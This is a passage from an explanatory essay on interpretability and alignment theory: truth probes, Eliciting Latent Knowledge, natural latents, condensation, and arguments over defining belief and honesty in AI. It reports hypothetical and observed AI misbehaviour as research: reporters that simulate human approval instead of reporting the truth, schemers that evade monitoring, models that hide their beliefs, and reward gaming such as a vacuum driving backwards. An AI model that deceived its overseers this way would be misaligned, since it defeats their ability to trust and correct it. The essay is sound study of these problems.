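This probably doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. But their model was older, which fits the suggestion that newer models represent truth more consistently.

There is also some good evidence of uniformity. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained only on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple facts about cities. Probes transferred less well when the model had to work something out. Given "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" and a list of five, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so truth was partly readable, but not in the same direction. Probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it,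 also turned the truth direction for simple facts by almost a right angle. All four models in the study were small, and the probes read only the last token, so truth may be present in a form that these probes can't use.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four but largely failed on *sycophantic lying*, scoring about 0.55. To produce these lies, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a user with an invented expert biography had stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie.

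That label may be wrong. A student who defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed her mind, in which case a probe would be right to detect no lie. Ying and colleagues did find a single direction that works on every kind of example, including the sycophantic ones, by training on all of them together. But a probe trained on examples of deference may partly have learned to detect deference.

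Their steering experiments are a more serious problem for calling this direction a belief. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. At least in this model, the general direction best meets the standard of uniformity but seems to do poorly on use, where the less uniform directions do better.

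Another weakness of a probe with only two classes is that it must label every statement true or false, including those the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes. For the doctor, this could matter more than a few points of accuracy, since a model that lacks information about lupus is very different from one that has ruled it out.

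### From active concepts to attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) places such work in a larger programme. He argues that we need to know which propositions a system represents and how it relates to them, as well as which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A system that represents an earthquake happening may believe that one has happened, want one to happen or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these relations to a proposition *propositional attitudes*.

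Chalmers's goal is *thought logging*, a record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. Some of these are *occurrent*, meaning currently active, and in a neural network they would be in the activations. Others are *dispositional*, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and would be in the weights. The truth probes do not yet provide a log of either kind. They read the activations that a statement produces when a researcher presents it, so they reveal how the model responds to that statement, not what it was considering beforehand. This method would not work on Flint's vacuum, because nobody can show it sentences about psychology.

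The programme has a precedent in the philosophical problem of *radical interpretation*. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson had posed a harder version, in which we know only how the person behaves. Flint's problem resembles Lewis's, except that Lewis took Karl's location as known.

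Chalmers allows *generalized* attitudes, which avoids the objection that machines can't have beliefs because beliefs require a mind. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. This makes the search easier to begin, but a definition that includes thermostats needs further conditions before Flint can use it to decide which machines to worry about.

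### Holding a fact without understanding it

The child whose house burned down meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Her belief that faulty wiring caused the fire is true, she would deny that the wiring was sound, she holds the belief in the same way as her other beliefs, and she relies on it when she tells her friends what happened. Yet she has no idea how faulty wiring starts a fire. The standards require only logical coherence, which connects a fact to its negation and its rewordings but not to its explanation.

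Researchers could probe a model for the explanation too, for instance by checking what it holds to be true about the heat from a loose joint at different currents. But the model could have memorised each answer separately, which would make it a look-up table of beliefs. To rule this out, researchers would have to use currents and resistances new to the model, so that it had to calculate whether each statement was true. That calculation takes two steps, and in Poulis and colleagues' tests, two steps of arithmetic were enough to blur the difference between true and false in the activations. If a probe found nothing, researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the model lacked the answer or the probe couldn't read it.

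## Matching a machine's concepts to ours

Researchers can test a probe only on statements people can write down. That works if the model represents the world using roughly our concepts. An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. A machine whose ontology was very different from ours might have no internal state that corresponds to "diamond" or "patient", even if it predicted very well what diamonds and patients do.

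### Diamonds without carbon atoms

In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems to have a precise definition, which is carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. In the agent's model, atoms are basic objects, and each has a number for its element. Carbon is 6, so the agent's goal is to maximise the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. The agent then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, and builds a more accurate model from them. The new model contains no 6s, so if the agent applies its old goal literally, it counts zero diamonds whatever it does.

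A person would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep the same goal. *Ontology identification* calls this step *utility rebinding* and gives no formula for it. Forbidding the agent from changing its ontology doesn't help. An agent that can only consider worlds of basic atoms would still have to explain nuclear experiments, and its simplest explanation might be that a gigantic computer, built from basic atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds outside the computer. Defining the goal by what the camera shows is worse, because the agent could hold up pictures of diamonds.

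After the discovery, the goal could most naturally refer to whatever caused the old observations of carbon and forms the same four bonds, which picks out nuclei with six protons. This doesn't settle cases like carbon-14, which has six protons and forms the same bonds but has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Whether it counts depends on why anybody wanted diamonds. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, who have some of the mental abilities that we value in people and lack others. The *ontology identification problem* is to find the things in an agent's model that our goals are about, even as the model changes, and cases like these make it partly a question about values.

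New physics is an extreme example. A real agent would probably run into the problem much earlier, when it found a more efficient way to represent the diamonds it already knew about.

### Values about things nobody observes

People's goals raise the same difficulty. John Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* that we mostly care about *latent variables*, quantities we don't observe directly but infer because they explain what we do observe. For example, a man whose sister went missing ten years ago wants her to be happy. He may never find out whether she is, and he doesn't merely want to believe it.

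Wentworth represents such a person as choosing actions to maximise

E[u(Z)]

where Z stands for the latent variables in the person's own model of the world, u measures how good their values are, and E is the average according to that model. An AI system that wants to help has two options, both bad. If it uses the person's model, it will predict the world no better than he does. If it uses its own, Z may not be in it. Someone can value the happiness of ghosts, and no improvement in the machine's model will tell it what to do about them.

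Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds. She ranks a world low if the pictures include a news report of a mass grave, but she doesn't know about killings that the pictures leave out, so the system learns that she prefers massacres to go unreported.

The *pointers problem* is to specify which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in our own model, and what "correspond" means. Some of our concepts clearly correspond to something in the world. The concept of a tree is one example, since an alien could notice that examining one tree helps it predict what the next will be like, whatever else it believed.

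### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, turned the problem into one about training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. An AI system operates it as follows:

1. A *predictor* takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
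2. People judge which predicted videos look good.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted videos people would approve of, and carries them out.

In some of the sequences that look good, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some way have computed what happens to the camera. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* is how to extract that information from the predictor.

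The natural approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully when people can't be sure.

Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the video and a the actions. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in training:

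- The *direct translator* computes its answer from z. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among them and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from seeing v and a.

The person is right in every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers, and training, which scores only answers, rewards them equally. When the thief fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes while the translator is penalized for avoiding them.

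Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case. One side proposes a method, and the other tries to describe a situation in which training would still produce a bad reporter.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Let the person who operated the vault label the videos | She knows about tricks that a viewer would miss | The reporter simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could devise |
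| Use AI assistants to teach people more before they label anything | The labels would then cover subtler tricks | Training may discover things about the vault more cheaply than any process people can follow |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A translator doesn't need a whole model of a person | If the predictor works with billions of tiny details, translating them may be more complicated than simulating a person |
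| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may still be quicker on the training cases |
| Penalise reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's calculation | The theft comes before the final footage | A thief rigs the camera first, so a reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it is clear that nobody will notice |

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the penalty on slow reporters as more promising than the other proposals, because well-chosen training cases might make simulating a human require a lot of computation. Still, none of the proposals solves the worst case.

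They worry most about a case in which the most accurate model of the vault has no variable for "diamond" or "thief". A person could use that model to predict the footage perfectly and still not know how to read the answer from it. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose a finite set of plain factual answers were enough to fix the translation for every future case. If the translation also depends partly on what we value, where would the information about our values have come from? One commenter answers that it came from the assumption that a true boundary exists between the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. But many boundaries could fit the same finite set of answers, so people would still have to choose a training method that prefers the right one.

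### What has happened since 2021

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, and ran a competition for proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one family of entries that tried to recognise a simulator by how useful its activations are for predicting people. But the truth about the vault also helps predict what people will believe about it, so this test might mistake a good translator for a simulator.

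In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues tested the problem on language models that they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on easy questions without "Bob" could still pick out most of the right answers to harder questions with "Bob". This is encouraging evidence that probes can generalize from easy cases to hard ones. But the models had learned from human text, and the questions were about things people have words for, so the experiment didn't test a mismatch between the model's ontology and ours.

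ARC itself turned to explaining how networks produce their outputs. Normally, the predictor outputs a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If we could explain how this happens, we could reject a new plan that led to the same picture for a different reason, even without knowing the reason. This method, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is the most attractive of ARC's ideas for dealing with a machine that has concepts we lack, because it doesn't require translating them. But it would also reject harmless plans that work in new ways.

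*Low Probability Estimation* describes a second use. If a system causes a catastrophe on one input in 100,000 and we can test only 10,000, we have about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. An explanation of how the network works might let us estimate the risk anyway. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC's Michael Winer, describes the hoped-for procedure, in which researchers would watch structure form during training, use it to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower that estimate.

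In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher doubts that such explanations would reliably cover a model's scheming, because scheming needn't affect the model's performance in training and an explanation of limited size has to leave something out. A 2026 reply from ARC promises answers that are clearer and bolder, though not necessarily more reassuring.

Paul Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* gives his odds for the two bets his plan relies on. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Much work remains. In 2026, ARC ran a public contest to improve its estimates for small networks with random weights,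 which haven't learned anything.

### Natural latents

Wentworth has taken a different route, and asks when two agents' concepts must match. In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions about these but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

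- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it in any sizeable part of the container, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one part from the details of a distant one.

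Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one of two kinds, one landing heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of 100 flips of this coin. The kind of coin satisfies mediation exactly, because only the bias connects the batches. It very nearly satisfies redundancy, because the majority in a batch points to the wrong kind less than once in 10,000 times, so either batch leaves less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about the kind. With one flip per batch, redundancy would fail badly, since a single flip leaves 0.88 of the original 1 bit.

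Alice thinks of the coin as "heads-heavy" or "tails-heavy". Bob thinks about a weight inside it, and has variables for its metal, its size and its exact position. Wentworth and Lorell's *translation theorem* covers any such pair. Suppose that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that the latent variables of each satisfy mediation. Then

Alice's latent is certain to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

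For one direction, suppose Alice can compute her latent from X₁ alone, as f₁(X₁), or from X₂ alone, as f₂(X₂). Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. The value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob can also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which gives redundancy.

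The theorem also tolerates errors. Wentworth and Lorell imagine Carol, who flips a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. She records whether heads or tails won in a batch of 1,000 flips. A second batch of 1,000 would leave her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so the uncertainty about the winner that remains when we know the bias is at most

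0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The true figure is about 0.04, so the limit is loose but correct. The winning side isn't itself a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If the first batch had 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, and we couldn't predict that from knowing only that heads won.

For the vault, the theorem gives conditions under which a direct translator exists. If one of our concepts is natural over some part of the world, and a machine's latents fully account for how the pieces of that part are related, then the machine's state determines the answer to our question. The theorem doesn't show how to find the translator or limit how complicated it is. It also requires the machine to make the same predictions about the observations as we do, but we want powerful machines because they predict better than we do. A good thief can also remove the redundancy that a natural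 concept needs. Once he has rigged the camera, nobody can tell from the footage whether the diamond is there, so the concept is no longer natural over the evidence we have.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob can work out whether Alice would call the coin heads-heavy, but she can't work out what metal the weight contains. A machine could therefore have all our natural concepts and many others that we can't express.

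### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but an ontology has many, and Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* covers whole systems of variables. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions. The clerk has a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to keep the pile of fetched notebooks small for every combination of questions. Compressing everything into one notebook would save shelf space, but the clerk would have to fetch it every time.

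In the formal version, the answers are random variables X₁, X₂ and so on, and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent Λ_A has a *scope* A, the set of answers it contributes to, and it must be possible to rebuild every answer from the latents with that answer in their scope. The cost of a set of questions S is

cost(S) = the sum of H(Λ_A | all latents with larger scopes that contain A), over every A that overlaps S.

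The cost is at least H(X_S), the information in the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if its cost equals H(X_S) for every S.

In a small example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Each word carries 2 bits, 1 for the topic and 1 for the choice within it.

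| How the information is filed | Cost of word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word on its own | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic filed under all three | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the third arrangement is perfect, and it is the one that separates the topic from the words.

Eisenstat's main result, the *objectivity theorem*, limits how far two condensations of the same data can differ. If both are perfect, then for any scope A, all the latents in one condensation whose scope includes A together determine the corresponding collection in the other, and vice versa. The condensations may divide information differently between levels, but they contain the same information at and above each scope. If they are only nearly perfect, the match is approximate.

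How closely the two systems' concepts match depends on the data. Eisenstat explains in *Research directions in condensation* (2026) that concepts pair off one to one if their scopes are different enough, and that otherwise each concept in one system may correspond to a few in the other. His example is a visual scene with one latent for the shape of a tree and others for its branches. If a branch is nearly as big as the tree, it is hard to separate what belongs to each. Demski adds that some data have no condensation close to perfect, and that the theory does not account for how much work the clerk has to do after fetching the notebooks.

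Kirchner made a first attempt to apply the score to real networks, including GPT-2. On the openings of children's stories, features from a sparse autoencoder scored better than directions from a standard statistical method. The highest-scoring feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", a single yes-or-no fact that carries information about all eight words of the opening. On a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had been repeated, the standard method scored better, because the autoencoder had split one 50-way choice into many separate features. Kirchner did not test the theorem's main claim, that two good condensations of a network agree.

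If people and a machine both condensed the same data perfectly, the machine could not have a concept that we lacked, because a perfect condensation contains only what is needed to answer the questions. So if a machine has a concept unfamiliar to us, either it is answering questions we don't ask, or one of us has organised the data badly, most likely us. If the data are the same, we could in principle find the missing concept by organising them better, but the theory doesn't guarantee that we could find it if the questions differ.

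### Whether systems converge in practice

Both theories describe conditions under which concepts must match, so it matters how often real systems meet them. Wentworth and Lorell argue that because children learn new words from a handful of examples, they must already have had most of the possible meanings sorted out. They also cite the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

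Huh's team took about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with those of the vision models. The best overlap was only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement and chance would give 0.01. The overlap is not an accident, but it is too low to show that the models share an ontology.

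Later tests have had mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the vectors that one text model assigns to passages into those of another, without using any passage encoded by both models. This works only if the two sets of vectors have much the same shape. In 2026, however, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that bigger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure between vision and language models disappeared, but the similarity in which items are close neighbours remained. So there is decent evidence that networks group similar things together in similar ways, but much less evidence that they organise those groups alike.

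All of these networks also learned from photographs and text that people produced, so they may have converged on human concepts rather than on the structure of the world. AlphaZero is a better test because DeepMind trained it to play chess from the rules alone, with no human games. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that simple probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations, such as the balance of material and threats to the king, which suggests that it had developed much of our ontology for chess without human examples.

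AlphaZero had also gone beyond human chess knowledge. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that mattered to its play but were poorly represented in human games. They kept only those that a second network could learn from example positions. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved. The sample was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice, but the result suggests that people can learn concepts missing from human chess by studying examples, even before anyone has named those concepts.

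We can't tell from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had discarded the ones that their second network failed to learn. Concepts are also unusually easy to learn in chess, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters describe the same board with the same pieces, and a player who misunderstands a concept will choose worse moves. Someone who tried to learn the vault system's concepts in the same way could check her progress only by predicting what the camera would show, and her predictions could all be right even after the diamond was gone.

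## Why alignment theory is said to need a definition, and the case against

Some alignment researchers think that making a system like the one guarding the vault safe requires first defining what it means for a machine to know, believe, refer to or understand something. Others think that engineers should proceed without definitions and add them later, if they need them at all. The case for definitions consists of four specific arguments, about a system's reports, its goals, its honesty and its answers in new situations, and a more general one about what happens when someone optimises for a badly defined target.

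### Checking what a system reports

Flint and Christiano's team at ARC both worried about machines that know things they don't tell us. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will rely on AI systems for facts that they can't check themselves.
2. A system that reports what it knows and a system that predicts what people would believe can give the same answers wherever people can check.
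3. To get the first kind of system and not the second, developers must be able to say what a system knows.
4. Therefore, they need an account of what it is for a system to know something.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Developers who reward correct answers to enough varied questions may get a system that reports what it knows, without first defining knowledge.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that some training methods can't guarantee an honest system, even if the developers evaluate every answer correctly during training. Their example is an AI weather reporter that sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Neither the reporter nor its developers can observe whether the sun was shining, so the developers' feedback can't depend on it directly. An agent is *robustly capable* if it acts optimally after any change to its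 environment, and honest if it accurately reports its beliefs. The proof represents those beliefs as a causal model of the environment. The theorem applies to any training method that doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others. Such a method may produce an agent that simulates the developers' evaluation instead of reporting its own beliefs.

Suppose the developers use the rain gauge to judge whether it is sunny, and the gauge jams at zero after training. An honest agent might work out from the temperature that the sky was overcast, but a simulator would answer "sunny" because the developers would mark that as correct.

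The theorem gives developers a reason to look inside the network for what a system believes, though it doesn't cover methods that do this, and it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. But Friedl and colleagues point out that no theory of knowledge is universally accepted, and they proved their result with a working definition of belief. So premise 3 still stands, but a working definition may be enough to satisfy it.

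### Giving a system a goal

Yudkowsky's diamonds and Wentworth's pointers problem lead to an argument about reference:

1. We want AI systems to pursue goals about things in the world, such as a patient's health.
2. A system can pursue a goal only through its own concepts.
3. Whoever sets the goal must therefore connect it to the right one of those concepts.
4. Doing this reliably takes a theory of when a system's concept refers to the same thing as ours.

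In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth hopes to read a network's concepts, choose one that would make a good target, and write it into whatever part of the network steers its search for actions. But nobody knows which structures in a network to count as its concepts. Researchers pick neurons or directions because these are easy to measure. Many of them carry a mix of unrelated meanings, and Wentworth takes this as a sign that researchers have chosen the units when they should have discovered them.

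The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the Quanta Magazine article *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that machines must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones. In one of her examples, a programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards.

One objection to premise 4 is that people now give AI systems goals in ordinary language. A current language model is very unlikely to interpret "don't bump into the furniture" as advice to drive in reverse, and developers achieved this without a theory of reference. Parents also teach children the word "careful" without one.

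But a model can interpret a request perfectly and still act on a different concept. If its training rewarded whatever looked careful to the raters, it may choose actions by whether they look careful rather than whether they are. Ordinary language therefore solves much of the problem of saying what we mean, but it doesn't determine which concept the model acts on.

### Calling a system honest or deceptive

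Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make the case about honesty from the practical problem of building a lie detector:

1. To deceive people strategically is to try to give them a false belief in order to achieve something.
2. Whether a system is deceptive therefore depends on what it believes and wants.
3. Developers can't test a deception detector without examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.
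4. Therefore, they need some account of the system's beliefs and goals.

The labels are hard to assign even for animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens doors. One clue is whether the dog persists when its owner is plainly sceptical. A language model that developers tell to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions, and a prompt that seems to make a model lie may have changed what it believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that honesty is "operationally undefined" wherever researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true.

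One way to avoid the argument is to weaken the definition in premise 1 and look only for false statements. But a monitor that detects falsehoods by checking against known answers can't be used on questions that only the model can answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the related point that methods for detecting deception inside a model assume a notion of deception in which the model's internal states matter.

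Another way is to keep belief but define it by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and others, under which an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed the proposition to be false. Researchers can test this by changing what the agent observes. If the agent acts the same either way, its belief is unidentifiable, so we can't use the definition to find out what Flint's vacuum cleaner has learned about psychology but not yet used.

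Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured belief without first settling what it is. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, could predict all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

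ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

where P is the chance that the model says yes, and a and b are fixed for each prompt. With a = 1.39 and b = 1, for instance, a model that believes a patient has a 20% chance of kidney disease is equally likely to recommend a test or not. At 50% it recommends one four times out of five.

For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some answers predicted the others well, putting two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate for a kind of instruction, and even a subject area, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Less capable models were much less predictable.

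Physics offers a precedent, since people used thermometers for well over a century before anyone could explain temperature by the motion of molecules. But thermometer makers had fixed points, such as melting ice, at which they knew what the reading should be, and they did not have to guard against deception. Smith and colleagues complain that research on deception lacks such fixed points. If a model consistently acted as though a sick patient were healthy, the formula would give it a low z regardless of what it had concluded. This way of measuring belief therefore seems good enough for ordinary use, but least reliable for a model that has a reason to hide what it believes.

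### Trusting a system on a new case

Queloz and Beckmann give an argument that concerns understanding itself:

1. Users have to decide whether to trust a system's answers in cases that no test covered.
2. To decide well, they must distinguish answers that track the structure of the subject from answers that rely on shortcuts.
3. Any vocabulary that can draw this distinction does the work of the word "understanding".
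4. Therefore, users need the concept of understanding, even if they avoid the word.

They call this the *reintroduction argument*, and direct it partly at *deflationists*, who say that models only multiply matrices or match patterns. A doctor who adopted that language would still have to ask which kind of pattern-matching deserves her trust, and any test she chose would rely on somebody's account of understanding. She might ask whether the diagnosis would change if the disease were different (Woodward), whether the model could handle similar cases (Hills), whether the diagnosis fits with the model's output on complications and treatment (Kvanvig), or whether the model has found a rule behind its cases (Friedman).

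People whom Queloz and Beckmann call *indifferentists* reject premise 2. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that those who demand "interpretable" algorithms often have a further aim, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, which they can pursue directly. In the podcast episode *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), Carlini, a security researcher, told Tim Scarfe that if a model gave the right answer every time, he might not care whether it had reasoned or used a look-up table.

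The history of aspirin partly supports them. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Their experience did mislead them about its safety for children with flu or chickenpox, in whom it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. But researchers found the danger by comparing groups of children, not by reasoning from Vane's mechanism.

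But nobody can observe that a model is right "every time". Carlini himself had tested models that played good chess in the usual notation. When he used an older notation, they wrote text that looked like chess but had nothing to do with the position. He thinks developers should expect this and train a model on the kind of data they will test it on. That is good advice for developers, but a doctor can't retrain the model and may not know whether her patient resembles anyone in its training data.

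Premise 2 therefore looks right for unusual cases, but Premise 3 establishes less than it first seems to. The doctor's questions are separate tests, and she could use all the results without deciding which one defines understanding. The argument shows that she needs such distinctions, but not that anyone must define understanding before testing a model.

### The general case for foundations

Wentworth defends foundational research more broadly in *Why Agent Foundations?*, starting from *Goodhart's law*: a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises for the measure. In a well-known story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and it made tiny ones. When they rewarded weight instead, it made useless lumps of steel. Since a powerful AI system would optimise much harder than a factory, Wentworth thinks alignment needs "True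 Names", mathematical definitions that still capture the intended concept under heavy optimisation.

One such definition comes from electronic security. Suppose engineers want a device's stray radio signal to reveal nothing about the data inside, and design it so that the two have zero correlation. If the internal signal S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the stray signal is L = S², their covariance is

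E[S³] − E[S] × E[S²] = 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0

so the correlation is zero too. Yet an eavesdropper who picks up L knows for certain whether S is 0, which is 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information, no eavesdropper can learn anything from the stray signal, however clever she is.

A definition doesn't have to be exact to survive optimisation. *The Plan − 2023 Version* explains that an approximation is safe if it is close everywhere. Let u be the true value of an option and v a measure that is never wrong by more than ε. If a is the best option according to v, and b is the best according to u, then

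u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

so optimising the measure costs at most 2ε. The danger comes from a measure that is accurate in familiar cases and badly wrong elsewhere, because an optimiser may go looking for the cases where it is wrong. By this standard, a rough definition of belief is fine if it is roughly right for every system, including deceptive ones. So far, nobody has shown this for the measure that Smolin and Wilder use.

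Wentworth also considers the good objection that markets produced decent nails, and people used unbreakable codes, before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. Wentworth replies that people also got markets and codes disastrously wrong many times. They could try again, whereas the early results of a failed attempt at alignment might look fine until it was too late.

A researcher in the field raises a different objection in *We are confused about agency*, arguing that AI safety is an engineering problem with a specific goal, like landing on the Moon. Engineers need to resolve particular confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it, and may never need a general theory of agents. Designing one system that works predictably is also often easier than checking whether an arbitrary system does. One commenter replied that safety research has only got about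 as far as the rocket equation, which engineers had decades before anyone reached the Moon.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also worries that researchers who start with a provisional concept and refine it along the way may drift from their original purpose without noticing. Honesty, for example, appeals to alignment researchers because a fully honest mind would reveal everything that drives its plans. In *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), an imaginary researcher pursues this hope by training a reporter to read facts from an AI system, such as where the cheese is in a maze. But the reporter can learn only facts that people know how to check, so it falls short of the original hope. This fair warning is a reason to keep checking a provisional concept against its purpose, though not necessarily to postpone the experiments.

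Theory may also arrive too late. The researcher who compares safety to a Moon landing suspects that developers could build self-improving AI with very little theory, and Christiano thinks ARC will probably not reach its most ambitious goals in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, around which much of this research developed, now concentrates on communication. People who say that we are too confused about agency usually conclude that developers should delay advanced AI until the mathematics is ready, but this answers the objection only if someone can bring about the delay.

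### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A con artist may understand exactly what his victim wants and use that knowledge to cheat her. An AI system can similarly understand what its users intend and do something else.

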